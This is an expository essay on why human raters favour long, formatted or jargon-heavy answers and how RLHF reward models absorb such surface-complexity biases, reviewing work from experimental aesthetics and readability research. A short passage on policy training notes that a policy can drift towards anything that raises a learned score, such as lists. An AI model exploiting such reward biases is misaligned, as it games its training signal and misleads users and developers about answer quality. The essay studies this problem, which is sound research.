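# Why raters reward surface complexity, and how that biases learned reward models

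## Preference labels, reward models and what counts as surface complexity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of several outputs is better. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output, such as a poem or an answer to an open question. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF was central to the first ChatGPT, and companies still use it as one part of training chatbots.

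Systems trained on preference labels tend to write long, heavily formatted answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how two versions of the open model Tülu 3 answered the question of what RLHF is. The version without preference training wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version with it gave similar information at greater length, in numbered lists with bold labels, even though its developers had used a training method designed to control length. Lambert's explanation is that many users like longer, complete answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. To tell whether this preference is a mistake, and whether it causes the finished system's behaviour, one has to follow the judgement through each stage of training.

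### From two answers to a score

A preference label records a prompt, two answers to it, and which answer a rater chose. The prompt might be "How can I sleep better?", and the answers may come from the same language model or from different ones. In some interfaces, raters also indicate how strong their preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each rating to a simple choice before training on it.

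A preference label records which of two answers a rater preferred, but not why, or whether either answer is correct. A rater who spotted a factual error in the rejected answer and a rater who liked the chosen answer's neat bullet points produce the same label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, because raters work under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

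Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a single number, its score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into that number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it sets the probability that a rater chooses $A$ at

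$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

Suppose $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives $A$ a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training infers scores from raters' choices. For each label, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose $A$ and 1.31 if the rater chose $B$. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the average penalty small over many thousands of labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

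Logistic regression gives weight to whatever predicts the outcome, which is how surface features come to affect a reward model's score. Suppose pairs of answers differ only in that one uses a list, and raters choose the answer with the list 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the list adds $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, to the score. This value is the same whether those raters found the list useful or were merely impressed by it.

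### From a score to a trained system

The last stage trains the policy, the language model that people will use. The policy answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the policy drifts too far from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what people want. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further towards anything that raises the score, including lists.

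Some methods get from labels to behaviour in fewer steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, by widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers. Best-of-n selection generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters. Developers can also replace the rater with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a well-known set of such tests, includes an explicit instruction to ignore length, so its designers evidently expected length to bias the judge.

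### Surface complexity and complexity of content

Surface complexity means the features that make an answer look elaborate, regardless of the quality of its content. Length is the easiest to measure, in words or in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The other features are visible structure (headings, lists, tables and bold type), rare and technical words, and apparent sophistication, which is harder to measure because it is an impression that equations, references and an academic tone create together.

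Complexity of content means how many distinct claims an answer makes, how those claims depend on one another, and how much reasoning a reader needs to follow them. It can be high when surface complexity is low, and vice versa. A three-line proof may take an afternoon to understand, while a two-page horoscope may take little reasoning to follow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates surface features with rewritten answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The versions below take the same approach, but all start from one plain answer, and the last row adds content for comparison.

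| Version | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Regular exercise strengthens the heart, builds muscle and lowers stress. | 10 |
| Padded | It is worth saying at the outset that exercise, if you do it regularly, has several benefits. It strengthens the heart. It also builds muscle. And on top of that, it lowers stress as well. | 35 |
| List | **Benefits of regular exercise:** 1. Stronger heart 2. More muscle 3. Less stress | 10 |
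| Jargon | Habitual physical exertion enhances myocardial function, induces skeletal muscle hypertrophy and attenuates psychological stress. | 14 |
| Plain, with more content | Regular exercise strengthens the heart, builds muscle and lowers stress, but the gains fade if you stop. | 17 |

The first four rows contain the same three claims. Only the last row adds new information, and it uses fewer words than the padded version, so ranking the rows by word count alone would misplace it.

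Changing an answer's surface without changing its content is harder than it looks. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the padded answer mentions thirty minutes of daily aerobic exercise and the stress hormone cortisol, neither of which appears in the short one. Someone who chose the longer answer might have wanted those details.

Longer answers usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effects of length and information, using GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them. They divided an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in it. They estimated information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Repeating an answer three times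 tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones.

So this judge did not prefer text just for being longer. The result is weaker evidence about skilful padding, since a text that repeats itself three times is easy to spot, and the judge was a language model rather than a human rater. Entropy is also a rough measure of what a reader learns, because an irrelevant sentence can be just as unpredictable as a useful one.

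### When a preference counts as overvaluing

A preference for longer answers is not a bias if the extra words help. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) lists this among its limitations, noting that people often rate an explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for a long answer. The correct correlation between length and preference may therefore be positive, and a method that forces it to zero could remove something people want.

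A rater or reward model overvalues a feature when the feature raises their judgement of an answer by more than it improves the answer. One way to test for this is to use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature, and see whether the preference remains when the content is held fixed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, build pairs with similar content and different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths and different content. A sound reward model should score the two answers about equally in the first kind of pair and still distinguish between them in the second.

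Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, apply the same idea to school mathematics, where a solution can grow from about 170 words to nearly 480 and stay correct. They ask that a reward model pick a correct solution over an incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long, not that it be indifferent to length everywhere. An older reward model in their test favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, were biased against surface complexity instead, and marked long solutions down so far that concise wrong answers could beat correct ones.

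The other way to find out is to let raters check their choices. A rater who picks the jargon version in the table, then looks up "hypertrophy" and finds that it means muscle growth, may well want to switch. If so, the rater originally overvalued the vocabulary. Checking is especially important for structure, where holding content fixed can mislead. A list of twelve steps contains the same claims as a paragraph of them, but a cook can find step nine faster in the list, so a rater who still prefers the list after using both has not made a mistake.

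Bharadwaj and colleagues use a more practical standard, under which a reward model should favour a feature about as often as people do on counterfactual pairs. This works well for detecting a model whose preferences differ from those of its raters, but it cannot detect an error that the raters share.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formally define a feature of an answer as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other measured features are known. Nobody observes the true reward, and many different reward functions fit the same set of labels, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer or a controlled rewrite, rather than more labels of the same sort.

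### Raters, labels and reward models

Raters, labels and reward models can each be biased without the others being biased. People often speak of "human bias" in a reward model as if it simply passed from the rater to the model.

Raters who overvalue length will show no sign of it in their labels if every pair they see contains two answers of equal length. Conversely, labels from raters who care only about correctness will favour length if the more accurate of two language models also happens to write longer answers.

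Preference labels may also come from sources other than people. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 81,973 preference pairs that many developers have used. Another reward model labelled 59,539 of them, GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and humans are listed as the annotators of the other 13,930. Of those 13,930 pairs, 6,709 concern safety, and the developers labelled these by a rule that prefers refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. Only the remaining 7,221 pairs, under 9% of the total, rest on human ratings of how helpful an answer was. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested reward models trained on a version of this collection, nevertheless treat its labels as human preferences. A tilt towards lists or jargon in such data is a real property of the labels, but it is weak evidence of what people prefer.

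Even when people provide every label, the pooled result may not describe any one rater's preferences. In the earlier example, the 60 choices in 100 could come from raters who all lean mildly towards lists, or from 60 who always want them and 40 who never do. The reward model learns the same bonus of 0.41 in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference. The score depends on who the raters were, which pairs they compared, and how the training procedure combines their disagreements.

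A reward model can also inherit a bias from the language model it is built on, even when that bias is absent from its preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, changing only the language model they started from. The reward models differed systematically in their values, and the researchers traced these differences to the original language models. The experiment does not show that a preference for length or formatting arises in the same way.

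There are three main possible explanations for why raters might favour elaborate answers. The first is arousal, based on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's proposal that complex and novel things excite us, and that we like them more as this excitement grows, up to a point, and then less. A rival explanation, processing fluency, is that people like what feels easy to take in. If so, headings and lists should make raters like an answer more, while padding and jargon should make them like it less. Third, raters who cannot check an answer may treat its length or technical terms as quality cues, or visible signs of effort and knowledge.

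## Complexity, arousal and liking in experimental aesthetics

Experimental aesthetics is the part of psychology that studies what people find beautiful, pleasant or interesting, usually by asking them to rate pictures or music. Complexity has been a central subject since Gustav Fechner began systematic work on it in the 1870s. The mathematician George Birkhoff later proposed a formula in which a figure's appeal rises with its order and falls with its complexity. Hans Eysenck tested the formula on polygons in the 1940s and found that it barely predicted people's ratings. If anything, people rated complex figures as more beautiful. Nadal, Munar and colleagues (2010) recount this early history in *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation* and credit Daniel Berlyne with giving the question its first firm basis in psychology.

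### Berlyne's theory and the Wundt curve

Berlyne's theory, set out in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), starts from arousal potential, the power of a stimulus to excite whoever perceives it. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) lists three kinds of properties that contribute to it. Psychophysical properties are physical intensities such as brightness and loudness. Ecological properties are associations with things that matter for survival, such as food or danger. Collative properties include novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict, and are so named because a viewer has to compare, or collate, things to notice them. A viewer notices novelty by comparing a picture with earlier ones, and complexity by seeing that the picture's parts differ from one another. Berlyne thought collative properties had the most arousal potential.

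Arousal potential affects hedonic tone, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the stimulus feels. Berlyne proposed that two brain systems produce this effect. A reward system responds to fairly mild stimulation and soon reaches its maximum, while an aversion system needs stronger stimulation to respond but has a higher maximum. Hedonic tone is the pleasure from the first minus the displeasure from the second, so it rises and then falls as arousal potential increases. Psychologists call this inverted U the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt, who drew a similar curve in the nineteenth century.

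A convenient way to write the curve is as a difference of two S-shaped functions. If $x$ is arousal potential, hedonic tone is

$$H(x) = \frac{R}{1+e^{-(x-a)}} - \frac{V}{1+e^{-(x-b)}}, \qquad b > a,\quad V > R.$$

Here $R$ and $V$ are the greatest pleasure and displeasure the two systems can produce, and $a$ and $b$ are the points at which each reaches half its strength. With the illustrative values $R = 1$, $V = 1.5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 6$, a stimulus with no arousal potential has a hedonic tone of 0.04, close to indifference. Hedonic tone is 0.55 at $x = 4$, 0.20 at $x = 6$ and −0.11 at $x = 7$, where the stimulus has become unpleasant.

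The peak is at about 4.2, where the responses of the two systems grow at the same rate. Until then, increasing arousal potential adds more pleasure than displeasure. Past the peak, the reward system's response approaches its maximum while the aversion system's response enters its steepest range. At $x = 5$, pleasure grows at a rate of 0.10 per unit of arousal potential and displeasure at 0.29.

The formula also shows why the theory is hard to test. Liking will rise with complexity if an experiment's pictures all lie between 0 and 4, and fall if they all lie between 5 and 10. Both results fit the theory, and nobody knows in advance where on the scale a given set of pictures lies. Finding that people like moderately complex pictures least would count against this version of the curve, as would finding that complexity doesn't raise arousal. Studies that measure arousal are therefore more useful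 here than studies that only check whether liking peaks at moderate complexity.

Berlyne also distinguished "interesting" from "pleasing". People can look at a tangled figure for a long time and call it interesting, yet not find it pleasant. In Berlyne's experiments of the 1960s, people tended to call irregular patterns more interesting and regular ones more pleasing. A single question about liking may therefore mix two judgements that irregularity affects in opposite ways.

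### The average viewer and the actual viewers

Many studies have found that liking follows an inverted U as complexity increases. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) asked whether this curve describes any individual viewer. They generated 144 grey patterns by filling a square with circles, hexagons, squares or triangles of shrinking size. They showed each pattern for one second to 30 young adults, who rated how much they liked it from 1 to 9. The same people later rated the patterns' complexity. Their average complexity ratings correlated at 0.95 with compressed file size, a common objective measure of complexity because irregular pictures take more data to store.

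Averaged over all 30 people, liking followed an inverted U as complexity increased. An algorithm sorted the participants into groups with similar ratings, and two groups fitted better than any larger number up to eight. Average liking fell with complexity in one group of 20 people (r = −0.79) and rose with it among the other 10 (r = 0.87). Both groups gave the patterns much the same complexity ratings, so they differed in how much they liked complexity.

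Güçlütürk and colleagues conclude that the inverted U can be an artefact of averaging raters with opposite tastes. The split in tastes cannot fully explain the inverted U, however, because the average of a falling straight line and a rising one is also a straight line. Liking must have followed a curve in at least one of the groups. For instance, raters who preferred simplicity might have liked all the simpler patterns about equally and the more complex ones less, while liking among those who preferred complexity might have risen early and then levelled off. The researchers found that a separate straight line for each group fitted much better than one curve for everybody, but they did not report a test for curvature within the groups. The comparison also favoured the two lines because the algorithm had formed the groups from the same ratings to which the lines were then fitted.

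The split is still consistent with Berlyne's theory as an account of individuals, because the points $a$ and $b$ in the formula could differ from person to person. Someone whose aversion system starts early would be on the downward slope for most of these patterns, while someone whose system starts late would be on the upward slope. The experiment does rule out, at least for these patterns, a medium level of complexity that suits everybody.

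*Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* (Güçlütürk and van Lier, 2019) repeated the analysis on a larger and less artificial set of data. The data came from an earlier project in which 353 people rated 25 song excerpts online. The 15-second excerpts came from genres as different as heavy metal, bluegrass and avant-garde classical, and forty other people had judged how complex the songs were. Two groups again fit the data best, with 190 people who preferred the more complex songs and 163 who preferred the simpler ones. Those who preferred complex songs were younger on average (31 against 37), and they included 65% of the men and 47% of the women.

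Güçlütürk and van Lier describe this as breaking down an inverted U, but their pooled data contain no inverted U. Across all listeners, the estimated curvature was close to zero and in the opposite direction. Complexity looked irrelevant to liking because two opposite tastes cancelled out in the average. The songs also differed in much besides complexity, so a taste for jazz over country music could be mistaken for a taste for complexity. The low agreement between listeners supports this caution. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, it was 0.10 for the whole sample and only 0.20 and 0.24 within the two groups, so most of the differences in taste remained after the split.

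*Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?* (Grzywacz and Aleem, 2022), a broader review of research on vision and hearing, also concludes that the amount of information in a stimulus can affect how much people like it, but that the preferred amount is highly individual. People tend to resist too much entropy (roughly, unpredictability), and qualities such as symmetry and rhythm compete with information to influence liking. This partly supports the downward half of the Wundt curve, but the point where the decline begins depends on the person. That variation matters for any reward model that learns one score from many raters.

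### Beauty, pleasantness and liking

Experimenters have often treated beauty, pleasantness and liking as interchangeable measures of hedonic tone. Marin and colleagues tested whether they are. In their first experiment, 206 women studying psychology in Vienna viewed one of three sets of 96 pictures, for five seconds per picture. The sets were photographs of everyday scenes, cartoon versions of the same photographs, and representational paintings, mostly from the nineteenth century. Each participant rated one of beauty, pleasantness or liking, as well as how aroused they felt, from very calm to very excited, and how complex and familiar each picture was. In a second experiment, 77 women without musical training gave the same ratings for 92 excerpts of nineteenth-century piano music, each 15 seconds long.

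The table gives the correlations between complexity and the other ratings, after Marin and colleagues had removed the influence of familiarity.

| Stimuli | Felt arousal | Beauty | Pleasantness | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Cartoons | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Paintings | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Piano music | 0.85 to 0.87 | inverted U | −0.26 | 0.29 |

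The link between complexity and arousal is well supported. People felt more excited by more complex stimuli in every condition, and for piano music the ratings of complexity and arousal were nearly the same. The link between arousal and liking does not have the single shape that Berlyne expected. For pictures, the only reliable relation between complexity and hedonic tone was that people found complex paintings somewhat more beautiful. For music, people found more complex excerpts less pleasant but liked them more. Only beauty followed an inverted U, which peaked at a complexity of about 4.4 on the seven-point scale and accounted for 11% of the variation in beauty.

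Even the close link between complexity and arousal needs some caution. The same person rated both, one after the other, and the complexity question asked about "felt complexity", so people may have answered both from one overall impression. Marin and colleagues also report that research on the nervous system has not supported the kind of arousal Berlyne proposed, and that critics doubt one dimension of excitement can cover the range of emotions people feel in response to art. Marin and colleagues still think the concept is worth keeping, partly because earlier work found that arousal mediated some of the effect of complexity on pleasantness, more for pictures than for music.

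Marin and colleagues averaged the ratings of each picture or excerpt before analysing them, so they could not have seen opposite tastes like those in the studies by Güçlütürk. Their figures suggest that tastes did vary widely. The average liking ratings of 26 listeners had a reliability of 0.82, which implies an agreement of only about 0.15 between single listeners. The same listeners agreed much more about how complex a piece was, at about 0.43.

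### Kinds of complexity

Nadal and colleagues examined whether the disagreement arose from different meanings of "complexity". They chose 120 images at three levels of complexity, half abstract and half representational, half works of art and half not. Then 94 students without art training rated the images' beauty, with no time limit. Ratings differed clearly with complexity only for representational images that were not art. Among those, the simple images were single objects such as a pencil or a bunch of bananas, and the complex ones were mostly landscapes, so the students may have preferred the landscapes for their subject matter rather than their complexity.

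The same students then rated 60 of the images on seven features, which reduced to three kinds of complexity. The first was the number and variety of elements, including colours, and beauty ratings rose with it. The second was disorganisation, meaning how hard it was to identify the elements and fit them into a coherent scene. Beauty ratings were highest for the best organised images and lower for the rest. The third was asymmetry, which had a weak inverted-U relationship with beauty ratings that could have been due to chance.

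Nadal and colleagues then checked whether this could explain why earlier studies disagreed. They sorted 15 published results by the kind of complexity the experimenters had varied.

| What the experimenters varied | Beauty or liking rose | Fell, or was lowest in the middle | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or variety of elements | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Disorganisation | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Asymmetry, alone or with elements | 0 | 1 | 3 |

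Twelve of the 15 results fall where Nadal and colleagues expected. The numbers are small, two papers appear in two rows each, and they sorted the results themselves with access to the published findings. The pattern still helps explain much of the confusion. If adding elements and adding disorder both count as "more complex", studies of complexity will contradict each other even when all of them are sound.

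Turning a paragraph of an AI answer into a numbered list with headings adds visible elements and also makes the page better organised. In Nadal and colleagues' data, both changes go with higher beauty ratings, so a rater's preference for the list would not show which change caused it.

### Pleasure from ease

In Marin and colleagues' experiments, familiarity predicted hedonic tone much better than complexity did, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75 for every kind of picture and music. Berlyne's theory can explain this if the stimuli were already past the peak, where less novelty would bring arousal down to a more comfortable level, but processing fluency explains it more directly.

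*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) proposes that the more easily people can process an object, the more they enjoy it. Ease may feel good because it means that recognition is going well, or because familiar things are usually safe. People then take the good feeling for a reaction to the object itself. On this theory, symmetry, contrast and familiarity please people because they make objects easier to process.

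The best evidence comes from experiments that change how easily people perceive an object without changing the object. Reber and colleagues showed people slightly blurred pictures of everyday things such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, they flashed an outline too briefly for people to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the picture faster and liked it more. Winkielman and Fazendeiro got a similar result with words. For example, people liked a picture of a dog most after reading "dog", less after a related word, and least after an unrelated one.

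Other experiments tested whether a pleasant feeling links ease of processing to liking. Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded the electrical activity of facial muscles and found that easily processed pictures increased activity in the muscle used for smiling within three seconds, before people gave any rating. In another version of the word experiment, people heard background music. The effect of the words on liking disappeared for those who learned that the music might affect how they felt about the pictures, but remained for those who learned that it might affect how easily things came to mind. So people seem to rely on the pleasant feeling that ease produces, and stop relying on it once they have another explanation for it.

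Viewing time also affects liking. Reber and Schwarz varied the contrast between circles and their background, and showed the circles for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. High contrast made circles more attractive at the shorter durations, but not at 10 seconds, when people could see every circle well. This suggests that high contrast made the circles more attractive by making them easier to see, rather than being attractive in itself.

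In its simplest form, fluency theory predicts that people like simple things best because they are the easiest to process. This fits the 20 people in Güçlütürk and colleagues' experiment who preferred simple patterns, but not the 10 who preferred complex ones. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) describes an addition to the theory that can produce an inverted U. When a pattern is extremely simple, people can tell why it is easy to process, so they discount the pleasure of that ease. When it is slightly more complex, the reason is less obvious and the pleasure adds to their liking, until the pattern becomes hard to process. An inverted U therefore doesn't prove that arousal is the cause, since fluency theory can produce one too. Neither version of the theory explains people whose liking keeps rising with complexity.

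### Pleasure from making sense of something difficult

The psychologists Laura Graf and Jan Landwehr developed the Pleasure-Interest Model in 2015 to explain why some people like objects that are hard to process. It divides the reaction to an object into two stages. The first is automatic, and the viewer feels pleasure if the object is easy to process and displeasure if it is hard, as in ordinary fluency theory. The viewer may then start to think about the object deliberately. This is more likely if the object feels difficult, which tells the viewer that more effort is needed, or if the viewer has an appetite for mental stimulation. If the object starts to make sense, the viewer finds it interesting and may like it more than something easy. If it doesn't, the viewer is left confused. An object that offers too little to think about is boring.

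On this account, complexity puts viewers off at first but also gives them a reason to look harder, and it raises liking only if they find something. Husselman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ball and colleagues tested this idea with abstract art. The works had low or high complexity at each of five levels of meaningfulness, which measured how readily viewers could find meaning in them. People judged the complex works more beautiful than the simple ones at the three highest levels, but complexity made no significant difference at the two lowest.

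Husselman and colleagues tried to extend this result to street art. In a preliminary study, 101 people rated the complexity of 195 photographs of graffiti and 99 others rated how meaningful the images were. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65, so too few images were complex but meaningless, or simple but meaningful, to vary the two properties separately. The researchers therefore chose nine images low in both, nine moderate in both and nine high in both.

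In the first experiment, 16 people looked at each image for eight seconds. They liked the complex, meaningful images most and the simple, meaningless ones least, a gap of about one standard deviation. They also felt more activated by the complex images and found them more pleasant to look at. These results fit the Pleasure-Interest Model, but because complexity and meaning rose together, they fit equally well with the explanation that people just like meaningful pictures. They also fit Berlyne's theory if all the images lay on the rising side of the Wundt curve.

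The second experiment was a stricter test. Another 16 people rated each image after six seconds and again after ten more. If thinking turns complexity into pleasure, the extra time should have increased liking most for the complex, meaningful images. Ratings of meaningfulness did rise most for those images, but liking rose by about the same amount for all three kinds. Husselman and colleagues suggest that forcing people to keep looking made them search for meaning even in the dull images, or that the early rating influenced the later one. Either is possible, but the prediction that distinguished this model from its rivals failed. The samples were also small, and the statistical tests treated the 144 ratings at each level as if they came from 144 different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Recordings of brain activity did not settle the matter, because a pattern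 at one site over the left side of the head reversed between the two experiments.

### From pictures to AI answers

Participants in these studies saw the grey patterns for one second, the paintings for five and the street art for at most 16, whereas a 300-word AI answer takes more than a minute to read. But a rater comparing two answers sees their layout at once, so an immediate reaction to headings, bullet points and bold type could influence the judgement before any reading begins. It is unclear how long such a reaction lasts. The effect of contrast on circles was gone after ten seconds, but a rater in a hurry may decide on a first impression.

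The task also differs, because liking a grey pattern can't be right or wrong, whereas raters have to judge which answer is better, and their instructions often mention accuracy and helpfulness. A rater can dislike reading an answer and still choose it. Marin and colleagues found that changing the question from pleasantness to liking was enough to reverse the relation between musical complexity and people's ratings. Changing it from whether someone likes a picture to which answer is better is a much larger change.

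Text also differs from visual patterns in that its surface can be much simpler or more complex than its content, whereas viewers can see most of a pattern's complexity without understanding anything. Fluency theory predicts that headings will make raters like an answer more but jargon will not, so a finding that raters like "elaborate" answers would be hard to interpret without knowing which kind of elaboration they liked.

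Under Berlyne's theory, adding headings, technical terms or length should make raters like an answer more up to a point and then less. But raters' choices could follow the same pattern because an answer can become too long to be useful, so the pattern alone would not show that arousal was responsible. A direct test would need counterfactual pairs at several levels of elaboration and a measure of raters' arousal, such as self-reports or skin conductance. The arousal explanation would gain support if arousal rose with elaboration and predicted raters' choices better than ease of reading or judgements of expertise did. The experiments in this section did not test this, because their participants did not judge answers.

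The Pleasure-Interest Model and the idea of quality cues are easier to tell apart. Suppose an answer contains an equation that only some raters can follow. If complexity pleases people because they make sense of it, the equation should raise ratings mainly among raters who understand it. If raters treat the equation as a sign of expertise, it should raise ratings most among those who do not understand it and so cannot check it. Ball and colleagues' result with abstract art favours the first pattern, but viewers of a painting have little reason to ask whether the painter knows the facts. Readers of an explanation have more reason to ask this about its writer, and psychologists have tested how they react to needlessly difficult wording.

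## How readers judge writing that looks difficult or learned

Writers often use difficult words to impress their readers. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a poll in which 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that such language has the opposite effect. Yet other researchers have found that readers think better of a text when it includes an equation or technical phrase that contributes nothing. Processing fluency can explain why long words put readers off, and quality cues can explain why an empty equation impresses them, but it is harder to explain when each effect prevails.

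### Needlessly long words

In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, while for others Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Multiplying each decision by the reader's confidence gave a score from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain acceptance). The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

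Replacing words by a mechanical rule can produce clumsy sentences, so readers may have objected to bad writing rather than to long words. The second experiment therefore used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, one plainer than the other. Half of the 39 students knew that Descartes was the author, and the rest thought the author was anonymous. But the translator of the more complex version may have been less skilled. In the third experiment, Oppenheimer replaced the many long words in a sociology abstract with shorter synonyms. If mechanical replacement lowered ratings, the simplified version should have been rated worse, but readers thought its author more intelligent.

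The table gives average ratings. Readers rated the essays on the −7 to 7 scale and, for the other texts, rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The last two columns give the correlation between complexity and ratings, before and after adjusting for how difficult readers found the text.

| Text | Readers | Simpler version | More complex version | Correlation | After adjusting for difficulty |
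|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Descartes | 39 | 6.5 if named, 4.7 if anonymous | 5.6 if named, 4.0 if anonymous | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 |

If long words lower ratings by making a text hard to read, the correlation between long words and ratings should shrink towards zero after adjusting for difficulty. It shrank substantially for the essays, where a statistical test supported this explanation, but only a little for the other two texts, where the test did not. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that needless complexity lowers ratings than that it does so by making a text hard to read.

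Even the effect on ratings is less certain than the paper suggests. It reports p < 0.05 for the main comparisons in the first two experiments, but the printed test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The third result has a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. All three results are in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments need direct replication with larger samples.

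Two further experiments made text harder to read without changing its wording. In one, 51 students read an essay in either Times New Roman or an awkward italic font, and those given the italic font rated the author as less intelligent (4.04 against 4.50). In the other, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or with streaky, faded toner, and those given the faded copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer argues that people who can see why a text is hard to read discount the difficulty and overcorrect. This resembles the earlier finding that people stop relying on a pleasant feeling once they can attribute it to background music. His explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, because difficulty can lower or raise a rating depending on whether readers notice its source.

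Later work supports part of the mechanism. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, an experiment with 650 people, jargon made scientific text harder to process even when the text defined the terms. However, FORRT, an organisation that keeps a record of replications, lists a failed attempt to replicate *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal*, a 2008 study by Alter and Oppenheimer. That study concerned a different fluency effect, so the failure is only indirect evidence against the experiments on long words.

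### Equations and neuroscience that explain nothing

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers, and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. For each person, one of the two abstracts ended with an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

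On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage depended on their training:

| Area of degree | People | Advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The average effect is modest, about a fifth of the standard deviation of people's rating differences. The estimate of −1.3 for the mathematically trained is also uncertain, and a benefit of about three points remains possible. Still, the equation impressed mainly those least able to see that it was irrelevant, as the idea of quality cues predicts. The Pleasure-Interest Model predicts no benefit for any group, because the equation made no sense. Eriksson notes that the groups may differ in ways other than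 mathematical training. Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

Irrelevant neuroscience can have a similar effect. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, such as the tendency to overestimate how many others know what we know. Good explanations gave a reason, such as the difficulty of taking another person's point of view, while bad ones only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the reasoning. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2008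 study, the neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students but not among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they included it.

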